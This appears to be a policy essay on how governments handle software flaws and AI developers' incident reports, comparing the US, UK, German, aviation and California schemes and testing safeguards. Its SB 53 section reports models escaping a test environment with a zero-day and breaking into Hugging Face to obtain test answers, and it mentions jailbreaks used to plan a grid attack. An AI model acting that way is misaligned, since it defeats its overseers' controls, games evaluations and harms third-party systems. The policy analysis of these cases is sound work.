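After the Snowden disclosures, President Obama appointed a review group of five former officials and academics. In December 2013 they recommended turning the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency. They thought defence tended to lose out inside a joint organisation because its successes were rarely dramatic and senior managers were more likely to notice new intelligence from spying. They also thought that private companies, which own most of the networks that need protecting, would trust a separate agency more easily.

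The new agency would still have belonged to the Pentagon, so the defense secretary would have been in charge of both defenders and attackers. The group also wanted different people to run the NSA and Cyber Command. It would have let the government keep a zero-day only briefly, in rare cases and after a senior review by several agencies.

Obama did not split the NSA. In 2016 its director, Admiral Michael Rogers, merged the defensive and spying directorates into a single operations directorate, the opposite of what the group had recommended. Rogers argued that the two sides needed each other's knowledge and complained of "walls of granite" between them. In 2019 the NSA partly reversed the merger by creating a Cybersecurity Directorate, which gave defence its own head again, but one who still reported to the NSA director.

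No public figures show whether the NSA disclosed more flaws before the merger or after it. But the agency kept EternalBlue secret for years while the two directorates were still separate, so separating them did not protect Microsoft's customers.

### Britain's process, step by step

Britain opened its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in 2016 as part of GCHQ. Two years later, GCHQ and the NCSC published their procedure for equities decisions and acknowledged that they do not disclose every flaw they find. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), a watchdog led by a senior judge, inspects the procedure and describes most of it in IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019*. If a GCHQ analyst found the router flaw, it would go through these steps:

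1. Officials start from the position that disclosing the flaw is in the national interest. They may keep it only if there is a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to IPCO's *The Equities Process*.
2. The Equities Technical Panel considers the flaw. Its experts come from the intelligence agencies, including the NCSC, and from the Ministry of Defence. They weigh how much the agencies need the flaw against the danger to users and the chances of a fix.
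3. If the panel cannot agree, the case goes to the Equity Board, which other departments join "as required". A senior civil servant chairs it, usually one from the NCSC, who answers to the NCSC's chief executive.
4. The board can pass a difficult case up to the Equities Oversight Committee. The NCSC's chief executive chairs this committee, which also checks that the whole process is working.
5. Officials review each decision within twelve months, or sooner if they get new evidence, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*.

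The defensive side therefore has a stronger position than in the American VEP, where the NSA is the secretariat. However, the NCSC's chief executive works for the director of GCHQ. In *The UK government publishes a vulnerability equities process*, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a group of technology companies, welcomed the publication but objected that nearly all the decision-makers seemed to come from the intelligence community. The companies wanted seats for industry and campaign groups. The American board at least has permanent seats for the Commerce, Treasury and State departments.

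Ian Levy, then the NCSC's technical director, defended keeping the centre inside GCHQ. He argued that if the NCSC were separate, the spies would still look for flaws, and "we would be much less likely to see those vulnerabilities" (Infosecurity Magazine's *GCHQ Reveals Why Some Flaws Are Kept Secret*). This is a good argument about flaws that the government's own hackers discover, but it does not apply to flaws that an AI developer reports, because a separate NCSC could receive those reports first and decide what to tell GCHQ.

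Levy also said the process would "almost certainly" have led to disclosure of a flaw like the one WannaCry used, the Bailiwick Express reported. But he said this after WannaCry had shown how much damage such a flaw could do, so we can't infer from it that the panel would have given up a very productive intelligence source before anyone had been hurt.

#### What the inspectors found

In 2019 IPCO saw evidence that GCHQ was making careful decisions about individual flaws, but questioned whether it was assessing the combined risk. Suppose GCHQ keeps 20 flaws, each with a 5% chance that somebody else will find it within a year. Each decision may look safe, but if the discoveries are independent, the chance that somebody finds at least one of the 20 is

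1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2022* was more favourable. Inspectors found that the process was producing reasoned decisions supported by enough evidence. But they asked how GCHQ, which runs the process for the whole government, made sure the process covered flaws that other public bodies had found or bought. If a police force could buy a flaw and never submit it, the process would have a gap like the one that nondisclosure agreements create in the VEP.

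IPCO had begun this work at GCHQ's invitation, and regulations gave it a legal basis in December 2022. Neither report gives the number of flaws that GCHQ keeps. According to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), the office took on the equities work and several other new duties without extra money, and its budget for 2025/26 fell by about 4%, to £15.31 million.

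### Germany's separate office

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) is a civilian agency with no spying mission. It opened in 1991 and grew out of the cipher office of the foreign intelligence service. The BSI answers to the Interior Ministry, which also oversees the federal police, the domestic intelligence service and, since 2017, an office that develops surveillance technology for them. The interior minister, one level above the agency, therefore has the same conflict of interest as the NSA's director.

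The law also allows the BSI to help the police and intelligence services with certain investigations. In 2015 the news site Netzpolitik published internal documents indicating that BSI staff had helped the federal police develop software for secretly searching suspects' computers, while trying to avoid being publicly linked to it. The documents would have given developers a reason to reconsider their trust in the BSI if that trust rested on the agency not hacking anyone.

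The office's head has little protection from the minister. In October 2022 Interior Minister Nancy Faeser removed the BSI's president, Arne Schönbohm, after a satirical television programme accused him of being too close to an association with alleged Russian links. A ministry inquiry later found no grounds for disciplinary action. An official who can lose the job this quickly may hesitate to refuse a request from the minister's other agencies, although this dispute was not about software flaws.

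Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2021 that the state has a duty to help protect people's computers, and that rules must settle the conflict between this duty and the police's wish to keep a zero-day secret. The coalition that took office later that year promised to make the BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency, more independent and to require every public body to tell the BSI about any flaws it knew of. The coalition collapsed in 2024 without passing such a law.

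### Aviation reports to NASA

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, but United had warned only its own pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead. NASA's analysts read each report and alert the FAA to urgent hazards without naming the person who reported them. They then remove identifying details, return the section with the person's name to that person as proof of the report, and put an anonymous version in a public database.

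A regulation bars the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who broke a rule by mistake can also avoid a penalty by reporting within ten days, subject to some conditions. Reporters are therefore protected because NASA, which receives the reports, has no power to punish, and because the regulation limits what the FAA, which has that power, can use.

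In the model of a developer's choice, this arrangement reduces r, the chance of retaliation, but does much less to reduce q, the chance of exploitation. A report about a confusing landing procedure is no use as a weapon, but a report of the router flaw would still contain a working attack after NASA's analysts had removed the laboratory's name.

Copying the aviation rule would not have settled the dispute over Fable either. The FAA can still ground an unsafe type of aircraft under that rule, and officials could similarly have said that they were restricting a dangerous product rather than punishing the company that made it.

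### Three schemes for AI reports

The table compares the rules for routing AI reports in the 2024 proposal for an early warning system for dangerous capabilities, the 2025 proposal for a national security incident regime, and SB 53, California's law for developers of frontier models. Counsel Stack reproduces the law's reporting section.

| Scheme | Who receives the report | Who else may see it | Limit on use |
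|---|---|---|---|
| O’Brien and colleagues (proposal) | A coordinating office in the Commerce, Homeland Security or Energy department | Working groups of agencies, companies and civil society; the White House in severe cases | Only in voluntary agreements |
| Ortega (proposal) | An unnamed government agency | Other agencies, the police and companies at risk | None specified |
| SB 53 (law) | California's Office of Emergency Services | The governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government | None in the reporting section |

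#### The 2024 early warning system

None of the agencies that might host the coordinating office is a spy agency. But FAS recommended the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, and after the June restrictions on Fable and Mythos, a developer might hesitate to confide in that bureau. O'Brien and colleagues noted that companies might have fewer concerns about reporting to the AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, because it belonged to NIST, which is not a regulator.

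The working groups would again involve the military. Those for chemical and biological weapons would include the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which ran the Bacchus germ factory project. In the paper's example of an AI tool that designs viruses, the working group's leader runs experiments in a Defense Department laboratory to check the danger. That might be necessary, but this kind of work also made other countries suspicious in 2001. The paper leaves open how the United States should share reports with allied intelligence agencies.

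The paper presents voluntary agreements as an alternative if Congress does not make reporting compulsory. Only these agreements would have agencies promise to restrict their use of a report. An agency that broke its promise would have to notify the coordinating office immediately, and an investigation would follow. But an agency that had secretly used a report to spy would be unlikely to admit it.

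#### The 2025 incident regime

Ortega would give one agency the power to investigate an incident and to order changes at every relevant developer. This differs from American aviation, one of the proposal's models, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the FAA makes the rules.

In Ortega's example, a criminal uses a jailbreak to prepare an attack on the electricity grid. The agency receives the full record of the criminal's exchanges with the model, including the model's reasoning. It then searches for other inputs that get past the same safeguard, so that developers can test their models against them. This is sound defensive work, but it would leave the agency with new jailbreaks, and the proposal does not restrict what it could do with them. The proposal also does not name the agency. If it were the NSA, the conflict of interest would be at least as serious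 as under the June 2026 order.

#### California's SB 53

California law requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The emergency office has no hacking mission, but it or the state's attorney general may send incident reports to the federal government. Either must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Nothing in this section of the law would stop the NSA from using a report that reached it this way.

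California's emergency office can accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own. The federal rule must be at least as strict about reporting and must aim to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, but the agency receiving the reports does not have to be civilian. A developer that chose to follow the federal rule would no longer have to send its reports to California.

SB 53 protects developers mostly by requiring little information in incident reports. A report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Neither a spy nor a defender would learn much from this.

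The law also misses some serious events. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a zero-day to escape from a test environment and had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the test's answers. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted that SB 53 or similar laws in New York and Illinois required OpenAI to report this. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual death, injury or very large damage. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

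Arnold and Llerena want reports to cover more events in more detail, and they want states to share them with the federal government, which has more expertise in national security. They also call for clear confidentiality rules to protect companies' intellectual property. Those rules would not be enough for a report like OpenAI's, because a detailed account could include the zero-day itself, which an agency could keep confidential and still use in attacks.

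### Testing five safeguards

Whoever receives the reports, a government can add safeguards. The table tests each of five against an earlier case.

| Safeguard | Test case | Would it have changed the outcome? | Could an outsider tell that the agency obeyed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | The NSA's programme for encryption companies | Yes, if the agency had obeyed | No |
| Access log | The 2026 encryption reports | Not by itself | Only through an inspector |
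| Disclosure by a deadline | EternalBlue | Yes | Only by knowing the starting date |
| Independent audit | The VEP from 2010 to 2013 | Probably | Partly, by trusting the auditor |
| Published counts | China's CNNVD database | Probably not | Not from counts alone |

#### Purpose limit

Snowden's documents suggest that the NSA's hackers exploited the programme for encryption companies. A purpose limit would have made this a clear breach, but the public would still have learned of it only through a leak. The ban on intelligence use that security experts proposed for the EU's reporting law would not bring breaches to light either.

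A purpose limit is still worth having because the other safeguards depend on it. If an inspector finds that a hacking team has opened a developer's report, the inspector can object only if a rule forbids the team from opening it.

#### Access log

An access log for the encryption reports would show whether the NSA's code-breakers saw the companies' methods before the public warning of 2 December, but not what they did next. Someone who understands a mathematical method can use it without reopening the file.

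Agencies also have to keep good records. When inspectors requested a check in 2023, GCHQ and the domestic security service MI5 could not find a "considerable number" of USB sticks, tablets and laptops. Some might have held top secret material, though encryption or a PIN protected most of the devices. IPCO attributed the losses to poor tracking of who had been given the devices. The agencies have since tightened their procedures.

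#### Disclosure by a deadline

A 90-day deadline would have required the NSA to tell Microsoft about the EternalBlue flaw by the middle of 2012. But only the NSA knew when it had found the flaw, so no outsider could have noticed a missed deadline.

A developer's report solves this problem because the developer knows when it told the agency and can ask the router's manufacturer whether the agency has been in touch. A deadline is therefore the most useful of the five safeguards for reported software flaws, provided that the agency cannot extend it without outside approval.

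The deadline for telling the manufacturer about a flaw should be short where AI has made it likely that others will find the same flaw. If others have a 50% chance of finding it within a year, their chance is about 16% within 90 days and 1.3% within seven days. The government can still delay a public warning until a patch is ready, because only the manufacturer needs to know at first.

When a report is about a model's capability, the agency has no manufacturer to notify. A deadline could instead require the agency either to warn the defenders who need to prepare or to give up its access to the model.

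#### Independent audit

An auditor who compared the NSA's files with the National Security Council's would quickly have found that the NSA was bypassing the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in the process's first years. The White House might then have enforced its own policy before the NSA had relied on EternalBlue for years.

IPCO's work on other subjects shows that an auditor needs legal powers to overcome a refusal to hand over documents, and that even with those powers it can still wait months. In November 2023, its inspectors asked the Foreign Office for documents behind some authorisations for activities abroad. The foreign secretary refused. The commissioner obtained the documents in September 2024, after a change of foreign secretary and a formal demand under the commissioner's legal powers.

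In another case, IPCO examined a code that told agencies not to ask telecommunications companies to hand over certain customer data voluntarily. MI5 and GCHQ had interpreted the code more loosely than the commissioner did. The commissioner ruled against them but accepted that following the code strictly would be unworkable. The government has since deleted the paragraph containing the rule. An auditor can therefore catch an agency interpreting a limit too loosely, but the government can respond by removing the limit.

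Other countries' watchdogs are interested in this work. In 2025, members of a council of oversight bodies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) discussed sharing guidance on reviewing such decisions afterwards, according to FIORC's summary of the meeting.

#### Published counts

Recorded Future could find the suspicious delays in the Chinese database only because each entry had a date. A yearly total would have made the database look excellent. The researchers analysed the delays afterwards, so publishing their findings probably did not protect users during the delays.

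The American VEP appendix has a similar weakness, because it counts the flaws the government disclosed but not those it kept. A better report would give the number of flaws received from developers, the number passed to manufacturers, and the median and longest delays. Developers could compare these figures with their own records. California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the state's emergency office to publish anonymous totals of the incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027. These totals will cover what developers reported, but the law does not require the office to publish what other agencies did with the reports.

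### Skill and clearances in a civilian body

A separate agency that receives reports needs people who can judge whether a report is serious. Critics of separation argue that those people work for the spy agencies, and that a civilian office would either make mistakes or send everything to the NSA anyway. The law can also require such forwarding. Under the 2015 Act, a civilian department receives each report through a portal and automatically forwards it to the Pentagon.

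Funding would solve part of the problem. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that a coordinating office with 15 staff and an $8 million budget could handle between 100 and 1,000 capability reports a year. At 1,000 reports, each staff member would have about 67 a year. The estimate assumes that working groups elsewhere would do most of the technical follow-up, and it does not cover the thousands of software flaws that AI models now find.

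#### Seconded staff

The civilian office could borrow experts from the NSA, who would work under civilian managers for a year or two. They would bring their clearances and know which attacks are realistic. Britain's AI Security Institute already draws on GCHQ experience through its interim director.

However, seconded experts eventually return to their hacking teams, and they will remember the developers' reports they read. The office could bar its borrowed staff from offensive work for a year afterwards, by which time manufacturers should have patched most of the reported flaws. This would protect the router's owners fairly well but do little about capability reports, because knowing what a type of model can do stays useful for longer.

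Experts borrowed from a security agency may also end up making the civilian office's decisions, much as NIST deferred to the NSA over Dual_EC_DRBG. The office needs at least a few permanent staff who know enough to disagree with them.

#### Split handling

The office could instead keep the report and ask the NSA only for the help it needs. In the router example, civilian staff could test the attack and call the manufacturer. They might ask the NSA only whether foreign hackers were already attacking that brand of router. Even the brand name would tell a skilled team with a good AI model where to look, so the staff could include it in a list of fifty brands or wait to ask until the patch was out.

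Security agencies can also share their secret expertise with outsiders, as the NNSA did when it gave Anthropic its list of warning signs. The NSA could similarly write tests for a civilian office to run on new models, and only the civilian side would receive the results. The office would still need some cleared staff because the tests might reveal secret methods. A coordinator outside government could more easily hire people without clearances, as O'Brien and colleagues noted, but it could not then receive classified information about what hostile states can already do.

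Split handling fails when nobody can judge how dangerous a finding is without seeing all of it. To check whether a new attack on an elliptic curve works, a mathematician needs the whole method, and many of the government's best code-breakers are at the NSA. Academic cryptographers could check some of these findings if the government let them and they agreed to keep the findings secret. When the government needs the NSA's experts, separation can't keep the method from the agency, and the public has to rely on limits on what those experts may do with it.
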